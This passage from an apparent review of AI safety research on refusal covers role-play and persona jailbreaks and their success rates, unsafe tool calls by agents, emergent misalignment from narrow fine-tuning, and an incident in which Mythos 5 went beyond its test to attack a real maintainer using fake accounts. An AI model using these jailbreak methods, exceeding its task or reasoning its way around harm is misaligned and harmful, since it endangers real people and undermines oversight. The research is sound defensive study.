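|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona, scenario and suffix each have little effect alone. Adding the scenario to a plain request raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 percentage points, but adding it to a request that already has the suffix raises the rate by 39.4 points, an interaction of 34.0 points. With the persona also present, the scenario adds 32.8 points without the suffix (from 17.7% to 50.5%) and 29.3 points with it (from 50.9% to 80.2%). The interaction is then −3.5 points, so combining the scenario and suffix no longer has an extra effect, as the persona has already made each of them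 more effective.

A very simple context-bound account, in which a model has a single habit of refusing blunt questions, would not predict this. Any one of the three parts makes a question less blunt, yet most refusals persisted when only one was used. A threshold would explain the pattern better. If each part lowers the refusal signal a little, one part leaves the signal above the threshold for most requests, and two together push it below the threshold for many.

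The exact sizes deserve some caution because the judges marked about 16% of their labels as uncertain. If all the uncertain labels were wrong in the way least favourable to the finding, the interaction could vanish, but combining a scenario with a suffix would still produce more harmful answers than using either alone. In a related run with one wrapper, the judge labelled 31.4% of Llama's answers to the harmless counterparts as harmful. The researchers couldn't tell whether the wrapper had led Llama to give unsafe answers to innocent requests or the judge had misread defensive advice.

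### Putting the refusal back

If role-play works by weakening a signal at the start of the answer, restoring that signal should restore refusal. The researchers tested this by steering the opening tokens of the model's turn with the missing difference, r − δ. At the best layer and strength, Llama refused every AdvBench request that role-play had got through, in all four wrappers. Depending on the wrapper, Gemma refused 92–100% of them and Qwen2.5 refused 71–100%. In Qwen3, steering restored nearly all refusals with the security-exercise and historical wrappers but only 0.2% with the military one. In the opposite test, ablating r on plain prompts stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

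These results are best cases, since the same requests were used to define the edit, select its settings and measure its effect. A stricter experiment used separate requests and undid only the average change made by one part of the wrapper. With no persona present, undoing the scenario's change lowered harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made Gemma refuse nearly everything, so it controls refusal without restoring the model's ability to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.

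In a more selective edit, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in Llama with the output they gave when the scenario was missing. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points on separate requests, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. The researchers suspected that these heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, but the effect varied with the wording of the instructions, so it remains unclear what the heads respond to.

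### The Assistant as a character

Some researchers also treat a model's normal behaviour as a role. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in many voices, and later training teaches it to play one character, the helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

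They had each model play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. Averaging the activations over a role's answers gave one vector per role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main line ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards, to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the latter end. The researchers defined the axis itself more simply, as

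v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the other roles)

Part of this axis exists before assistant training. When the researchers steered two purely pretrained models along it, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The Assistant seems to draw on kinds of people the model had already learned about from text, much as refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to draw on categories of danger learned in pretraining.

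Lu and colleagues tested what this means for safety with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to go along with a harmful question. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions without the character. Steering the models towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, mostly because they redirected the user to something harmless and only slightly because they refused more often.

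The researchers followed one such conversation turn by turn. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its activations started far from the Assistant end. Questions about the character's background moved them further away, while ordinary requests for explanations moved them back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but after its activations returned to the normal range, it refused the next one in half of the runs.

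Distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers only moderately well. In a larger experiment, each model first answered an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful one. The correlation between the model's position after the first answer and its rate of harmful second answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but models far from it did not always give them. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

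### Capping the drift

Constant steering would also push on a model that is behaving normally, so the researchers designed an intervention called activation capping, which acts only when the model strays. With v scaled to length 1 and τ as the lowest permitted position on the axis, it changes an activation h to

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 3, an activation at position 5 doesn't change, because the minimum is 0. For an activation at position 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it up to 3. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

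Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That reduction is relative, so with initial success rates of 65% to 89%, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. The three models were not frontier models and did not write out their reasoning.

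Models also left the Assistant role without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they drifted when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness, but hardly at all during coding. In one of these conversations, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap in place, it instead recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. A weakened character can thus affect both halves of harmlessness, refusing harmful requests and not causing harm directly.

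### Does refusal belong to the model or to the character?

If harmlessness were simply one of the Assistant's traits, a model playing somebody else would have no reason to refuse. The angel and demon results support this view, since the same model, with the same knowledge of harm, behaved differently depending on which it played. Comparing the two studies also supports it. Chowdhury and colleagues used respectable professionals as characters, and a persona alone barely affected refusals. Lu and colleagues used characters who were likely to comply, and these got the model to comply most of the time. The character's morals seem to affect refusals more than the role-play itself.

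Capping is evidence for the opposite view. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Evidently, a model can take on a character's name and occupation without taking on the character's willingness to do harm.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zhong and Li extracted one direction for refusal and another for a compliant persona. Steering Llama towards the persona lowered its refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Removing the persona direction in the late layers then restored the original refusal rate, while removing a random direction did not. Adding the refusal direction partly restored refusals in late layers but not in early ones. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a decision to refuse, and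 that the persona then blocks its expression. Because they chose the persona for its compliance, it is unsurprising that it suppressed refusal, and the result is useful mainly for showing where the suppression happens.

In fiction, a character can do wrong without the model helping anyone do wrong. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed models in simulated story worlds and compared each character's decisions with those the model made without the persona. At about three quarters of decision points, the model's default action already fitted the persona. When a persona called for crossing a line, characters did so 79% to 87% of the time under five of the models and 64% of the time under a GPT model. The underlying model therefore still affects how often a character crosses a line. A model that has a villain steal is portraying the character well, and this would count as a safety failure only if the text gave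 the reader usable help.

Together, these studies suggest that a model mostly still recognizes harm whatever character it plays, but whether it then refuses depends heavily on the character. This is an inference across different models and methods. Lu and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from the Assistant, but not whether it still represented the request as harmful.

### Why pushing on refusal alone falls short

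If a persona blocks refusal, strengthening refusal may not be enough. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, encountered this problem in Falcon-Mamba-7B. This is a state-space model, which carries information along the text in a continually updated state instead of using attention like the transformers behind most language models. They used a probe to detect harmful prompts and then steered the model towards refusal. This lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 5.0% for a jailbreak that dictates how the answer should begin, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing. The rate for persona role-play fell less, from 81.5% to 30.0%.

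Under steering, 169 of 200 role-play answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 before steering. In 28 of those 169, the model then supplied the harmful content. Steering had produced the opening words of a refusal, but the character was still in the prompt and appeared to bring the rest of the answer back into role. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

The researchers then computed a persona direction from what the role-play prompt added to the activations on harmful requests. In Falcon-Mamba it pointed partly away from refusal, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. They tested the two interventions separately and together, in a setting that acted on a single layer:

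| Intervention on Falcon-Mamba-7B | Role-play success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona has almost no effect alone, but it more than halves the rate that remains after strengthening refusal. If the two effects were independent, combining them would leave about 81.5 × (38.0/81.5) × (79.5/81.5) = 37.1%. The actual rate is much lower, which suggests that the persona matters mainly by undoing a refusal that has already started. This agrees with the late blocking that Zhong and Li found.

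The remedy did not carry over well to other kinds of model. In Mistral-7B, a transformer, strengthening refusal alone raised role-play's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0% in one experiment. Acting on both directions lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0% in another. The combination worked much better in Mistral-7B against a different persona prompt, lowering the success rate from 97.0% to 5.0% in a single run. The combination failed in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and in Zamba2, which mixes attention with a state-space design. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore describe the remedy as needing calibration for each model.

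### A professional context

Role-play assigns an identity to the model, but a prompt can also suggest the user's profession. A pharmacologist has to discuss controlled substances and a security engineer has to discuss vulnerabilities, so a model that ignored professional context would fail many of the people with the best reasons to ask. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this context reduces a model's refusals, and whether it does so only for requests within that profession.

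One experiment used eight harmful requests on different topics, including chemical weapons, software exploits, counterfeiting and fraud. Each request came after real academic text, either from the matching field or from one of the others. Another model scored the answers from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for full compliance. Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro generally scored higher when the field matched the request. For example, chemistry text weakened refusals mainly for the chemistry request, though the pattern had some exceptions. However, one AI safety paper on jailbreaks raised scores across all eight topics, to levels about as high as, or higher than, those with text from the matching field.

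Hung and colleagues suggest that models have learned from the literature that safety researchers discuss every kind of threat. They did not test this explanation. They also used only one request per topic, so some of the differences may come from the particular requests rather than the fields.

If a professional framing makes a model less cautious in only one field, its harmlessness could be either many context-bound pieces or one general concept. In the first case, the model might have a separate guard for chemistry that chemical vocabulary switches off. In the second, it might also consider who is likely to be asking. A chemistry paper is evidence that the user is a chemist, which makes a question about reagents less suspicious but doesn't do the same for a question about forged banknotes. A safety researcher might plausibly ask about either. The pattern does count against the idea that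 the model judges requests without regard to context.

### When relaxing is the right judgment

Whether such a model is reasoning well depends on how much it relaxes and for what. A simple rule is to answer only if

p × H < B

where p is the chance that the user will misuse the answer, H is the damage if they do, and B is the benefit if they don't. (When p is small, B needs no adjustment for the chance of misuse.) Suppose B is 1 and a bare question has p = 0.05. If H is 50, the expected damage is 2.5 and the model should refuse. A credible professional context that lowers p to 0.01 brings the expected damage down to 0.5, and the model should answer. But if H is 10,000, as it might be for a weapon that could kill many people, the same context still leaves an expected damage of 100. A sound judge would relax for the moderate risk and not for the catastrophic one.

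By this standard, the models are right to treat context as evidence but wrong to comply when that context isn't enough. The fault is clearest for subjects such as chemical weapons, where no ordinary professional context should be enough. Models also seem to trust the evidence too much. Anyone can paste in an academic paper, and if attackers do so as readily as chemists, it should hardly change p.

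The same reasoning applies to role-play, though the models' behaviour is harder to defend there. Asking the *model* to play an intelligence officer reveals very little about the user. A fictional setting can justify describing a crime, but working instructions are just as useful when copied out of the story. Chowdhury and colleagues told their judge to count an answer as harmful only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful aim, whatever its narrative form. Apart from the labelling errors, most of the harmful answers in their tables are therefore the models' mistakes rather than reasonable allowances for fiction.

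A model can also give a helpful but harmless answer instead of complying fully or refusing. Lu and colleagues steered Llama towards its Assistant persona, told it to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses. It suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Hung and colleagues fine-tuned models to look for such answers, and report that this made attacks succeed less often while preserving helpfulness.

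## Refusing in words and refusing in actions

Almost all the failures described so far ended in an answer for a person to read. Many models now also work as agents, using tool calls to search the web, run code, send messages and move money. A developer lists the available tools in the model's input, along with the information each tool needs. To use one, the model writes a short structured message, such as the name of a payment tool with a recipient and an amount. Software around the model reads the message, carries out the action and returns the result.

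A model makes a tool call by writing text, but safety training usually covers other kinds of text, so acting through tools is a new context for habits learned in conversation. In conversation, a model refuses by writing a sentence or two of apology and explanation. An agent can write the same apology and still make the tool call, which may do harm before anyone reads the apology.

### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

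In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues measured the difference between refusing in words and refusing in actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half were harmful, grouped into 384 sets of three prompts with the same aim: a plain chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a request with tools that also pressures the model in the style of a jailbreak. The tools included ones for wiring money, retrieving patient records and changing a grade. The researchers did not run the tools but checked the calls against 20 fixed rules, which flagged, for example, a trade without the required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless prompts, so ordinary carelessness explains few of the unsafe calls.

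Their main measure leaves out requests that the model would have answered in chat anyway:

gap = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made unsafe tool calls for 150 of those 289 requests, a gap of 51.9%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap, ordinary wording | Gap, pressuring wording |
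|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A small gap does not necessarily show good judgment. Command R made tool calls for only 11% of the harmful requests with ordinary wording, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

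The tool prompts named specific tools to use, while the chat prompts did not mention tools, so some of the gap may come from the more direct instructions rather than the tools themselves. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the gap in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause by computing a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts, measured just before the reply. In four of the five models, all except Llama, harmful prompts scored lower along this direction when the model had tools. In all five, a low score predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86.

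This looks like the enforcement failure that role-play seems to cause, in which the refusal signal fades at the start of the answer. If this fading alone caused the unsafe calls, restoring the signal should stop them. The researchers tested this by giving each tool prompt the score of its matching chat prompt. They also ablated the direction in chat to check that it controlled refusal there.

| Model | Chat refusals before and after ablation | Unsafe calls that restoring the signal prevented |
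|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 34% |

Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in every model but Gemma, which had made few to begin with. A weakened signal along this direction is therefore at most part of the explanation. The rest could be an enforcement failure, if refusal also depends on other directions, layers or token positions. It could also be a recognition failure: a model that would refuse a question about falsifying grades may not represent the same aim as harmful when it is given as a task for a grading tool. The experiment cannot distinguish between these failures because the researchers did not measure harmfulness separately at the end of the request, and the direction they used mixes harmfulness with refusal.

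The result is also less informative for Qwen and Gemma, where ablating the direction *increased* refusals, so the direction fails the usual test of a refusal direction. The clearest case is Command R, where ablation halved refusals in chat, but restoring the signal prevented only about a third of unsafe calls (roughly 12 out of 36).

When restoring the signal did work, the model usually made no tool call rather than a safer one. For a harmful request, that is often the right outcome. But in Mistral and Llama, steering along the same direction strongly enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also prevented 87% to 90% of harmless ones. Gentler steering in Mistral lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of prompts without reducing harmless tool use.

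### A refusal and a call in the same turn

Some agents do recognize harm in words while they act. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool for fetching web pages. As in their study of languages, each of the 296 harmful requests came with a link to a relevant page. The models also received harmless requests to summarize the same pages. Depending on the model, they fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and 95% to 100% of the harmless ones.

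Of the calls made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share was highest in Mistral-Nemo-12B, at 46.6%. After reading the page, that model gave harmful answers in 86.8% of the same cases. These two shares add up to 133.4%, so the model must have refused and then given a harmful answer in at least 33.4% of cases. The refusal followed the call, so the model may have recognized the harm only after writing the call, but that would not explain why it went on to help.

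Fetching a page is less serious than wiring money, and a careful assistant might read a page before deciding what to do. Counting tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from its own knowledge instead. In total, it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of the requests, the third-highest rate of the seven models.

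Whether a model calls a tool depends partly on the purpose of the request. The researchers split 147 of the requests into a topic, a requested operation and a detail, then replaced or removed each part. Replacing the operation with a neutral one, such as "describe" for "explain how to produce", raised the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average. Neutralizing the topic raised it by 8 points, and removing the detail by 7. When a request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational aim, six of the seven models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. Reacting only to alarming topics would not produce this pattern, although the edits changed the wording as well as the meaning.

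### Training on words and testing on actions

If a model uses the same concept of harm when it writes and when it acts, teaching it to refuse in words should also reduce its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this in a small pilot by fine-tuning each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. The training examples contained no tools and did not overlap with the test requests.

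The rate of calls for harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still fetched the page for 94.9% to 99.0% of harmless requests. The results for the other four models are hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer calls for harmful requests, but its rate for harmless requests also fell, to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped making calls for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

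The three successes are evidence against a complete separation between refusing in words and refusing in actions. They also contrast with the visual grounding experiment described earlier, in which training on word answers did not carry over to marking locations. But the pilot used one training run per model, and the only harmless requests it tested were for summaries. The models may have become wary of anything that sounded dangerous, including legitimate requests, and this test would not have detected that.

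An intervention on activations gave similarly mixed results. The researchers computed a refusal direction with no tools present, then steered the models along it and subtracted the effect of steering along a random direction. Tool calls for harmful requests fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The test was inconclusive in the other three models. Written refusal and tool use seem to share some mechanisms, but how much they share depends on the model.

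### Why safety may be harder to carry to new tasks

Agents also receive legitimate tasks that they could carry out in a harmful way. They have to find a safe way to do these tasks rather than decline them. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue that the ability to do a task safely is inherently harder to generalize than the ability to do the task.

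Suppose an agent learns a rule f that turns a task θ into behaviour. The rule's Lipschitz constant L is the most that the behaviour can change for a given change in the task. It is the smallest number for which every pair of tasks satisfies

‖f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

Examples are a good guide to new tasks when L is small, because similar tasks then need similar behaviour, and a poorer guide when L is large. For example, a drone that ignores obstacles flies straight to its target, so moving the target by a metre barely changes the path. But if the drone has to avoid a building, the same move can switch the best route from the left side to the right.

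The formal result concerns a simpler problem, in which an agent controls a system that disturbances can push off course. One controller performs best on average, while a safe one performs best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions,

L_safe ≥ α³ / (a(2 + 4b²/r)) × L_unsafe

Here, a is how strongly the system's state carries over to the next step, b is the strength of the agent's actions, r is the minimum cost of acting, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how these quantities align. If α, b and r are all 1, the factor is 1/(6a). With a = 0.05, the safe rule's constant is at least 3.3 times as large. With a = 0.2, the factor is only 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe rule is more complex. But in simulations, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe rule, even when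 the theorem's conditions did not hold.

The researchers also trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent was a small neural network that flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. The other was Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that learned from GPT-5.2 how to work with customer records. Its safe teacher followed rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table shows how much the agents' behaviour differed from their teacher's.

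| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language model, ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language model, follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

This argument differs from the claim that the concept of harm is fragmented. The banned regions are the same for every quadcopter task, so there is only one thing to learn about what to avoid, but the route that avoids them changes with the task. An agent could likewise have a fully general concept of harm and still fail to find a safe way to do an unfamiliar task, so unsafe behaviour on new tasks is weak evidence that the concept is fragmented.

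The theory explains less about why models failed to refuse in the tool experiments, because refusing is much the same behaviour whatever the harmful request. It also covers only imitation learning, and the theorem uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for how hard it is to generalize. In the experiments, a model can depart from the safe teacher's behaviour without doing something harmful.

### The Mythos 5 incident

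In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond this task and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

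Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tests whether this mistake explains the attack. The researchers replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access, starting from the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether an attack was within the scope of the task.

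With about four clarifications indicating that the victim was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

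This could be a failure of enforcement or of recognition. A correct answer to a separate question shows that a model can recognize the harm, but not that it does so during the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. In some of the others, the model may never have represented the attack as harmful, which would be a recognition failure. The researchers could not tell whether this happened because they did not measure activations.

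When models did discuss whether the target was real, they often reasoned badly. Mythos 5 frequently treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the goal of completing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same problem, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A general concept of harm would not prevent an attack if the model had first persuaded itself that there was no victim.

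The researchers suggest that alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have the information about training they needed to test this. To check whether the behaviour was specific to one episode, they ran eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

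A low rate did not always reflect concern about harm. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. Anthropic's newer models mostly stopped because they judged an attack harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. If they did, their restraint may also depend on context and could weaken when they do not suspect a test.

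## Why narrow training in bad behaviour can spread

Most of the failures described so far involve good behaviour that doesn't carry over to a new context. Researchers can also train a model to behave badly in one context and then test it in others. The bad behaviour should stay in the trained context if harmlessness is a set of separate habits, and spread if a single concept underlies them. In emergent misalignment it does spread, but unevenly.

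### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and followed it with a longer study in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

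Three comparisons help to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but without the malice that the insecure-code models showed elsewhere. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. Giving flawed code to a user who wanted working software betrays that user, whereas the same code helps a user who asked for an example of a flaw.

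The third comparison separates the two halves of harmlessness, which are refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones safely. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, even though they volunteered harmful answers to innocent ones. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its results on a standard jailbreak test showed no strong change. If one mechanism controlled both halves, damage to it should have weakened both.

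The effect does not require safety training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that had only been pretrained, on the insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside the code of a web application. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the same model trained on secure code did not. The exact rate is uncertain, because malicious code in an answer can be counted either as the trained behaviour or as a sign that it has spread. Still, the link between insecure code and other bad behaviour seems to come at least partly from pretraining.

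### The toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned in several subjects when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers during reinforcement learning, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

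To find out why narrow training in bad behaviour spreads, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations while the model processed pretraining text. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000, limiting the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding any of the ten features with the strongest effects made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the badly trained models behave better.

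The most powerful feature was one called the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character without scruples. Its peak activity separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUC of 0.93. Role-play prompts and narrow training in bad behaviour therefore seem to activate some of the same internal mechanisms. This fits the evidence from the Assistant Axis that a model's normal good behaviour is partly a trait of the character it plays.

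The researchers also tested why training would strengthen this feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made the bad answers in every incorrect-advice dataset more probable and the good answers in almost all the correct-advice datasets less probable. A model can therefore learn to give bad car advice quickly by activating the persona, which also brings out the persona's other behaviours.

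However, the persona does not control every kind of bad behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The kind of bad behaviour also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

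### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could, in principle, learn to behave badly only on medical questions. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to learn than behaving badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument as based on measures of efficiency and stability.

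An invented example shows how efficiency could favour the general solution. Suppose that training can adjust two weights. The first, *g*, strengthens a general bad character that the model already has, and the second, *m*, affects medical questions only. The push towards a bad medical answer is

push = 4g + m

The general weight has the larger effect because pretraining has already built the character. Both weights start at zero, and training changes each in proportion to its effect, so *g* grows four times as fast as *m*. The push reaches 4 at about g = 0.94 and m = 0.24. On a non-medical question, *m* does nothing, but *g* still supplies a push of 3.76, so almost all the bad behaviour spreads. Using the medical weight alone would require m = 4, a change about four times as large overall.

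Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution that fitted the training data equally well but spread the bad behaviour meaningfully less. They found none, but they tested only one model and one dataset, and varied only the schedule.

Orgad and colleagues showed that a narrower solution exists, using the pruning method they had applied to harmful answers. They identified weights behind bad medical, dangerous sports or risky financial advice, and deleted them from the original model before the bad training. The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones, but it spread much less to other subjects. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of advice also limited the spread from training on another. Deleting random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

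The spread therefore depends partly on weights that the three kinds of advice share. But deleting the weights that produce answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by a smaller amount. Orgad and colleagues conclude that complying with harmful requests and becoming broadly misaligned are distinct phenomena. This is consistent with the finding that the insecure-code models kept refusing harmful requests.

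### A single tangle of traits?

These results could mean that a model's good and bad traits are all linked, so that changing one changes the others. Earlier work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues seemed to find that link. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier team computed a difference-of-means direction from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better. Directions from models trained on different bad advice were also very similar.

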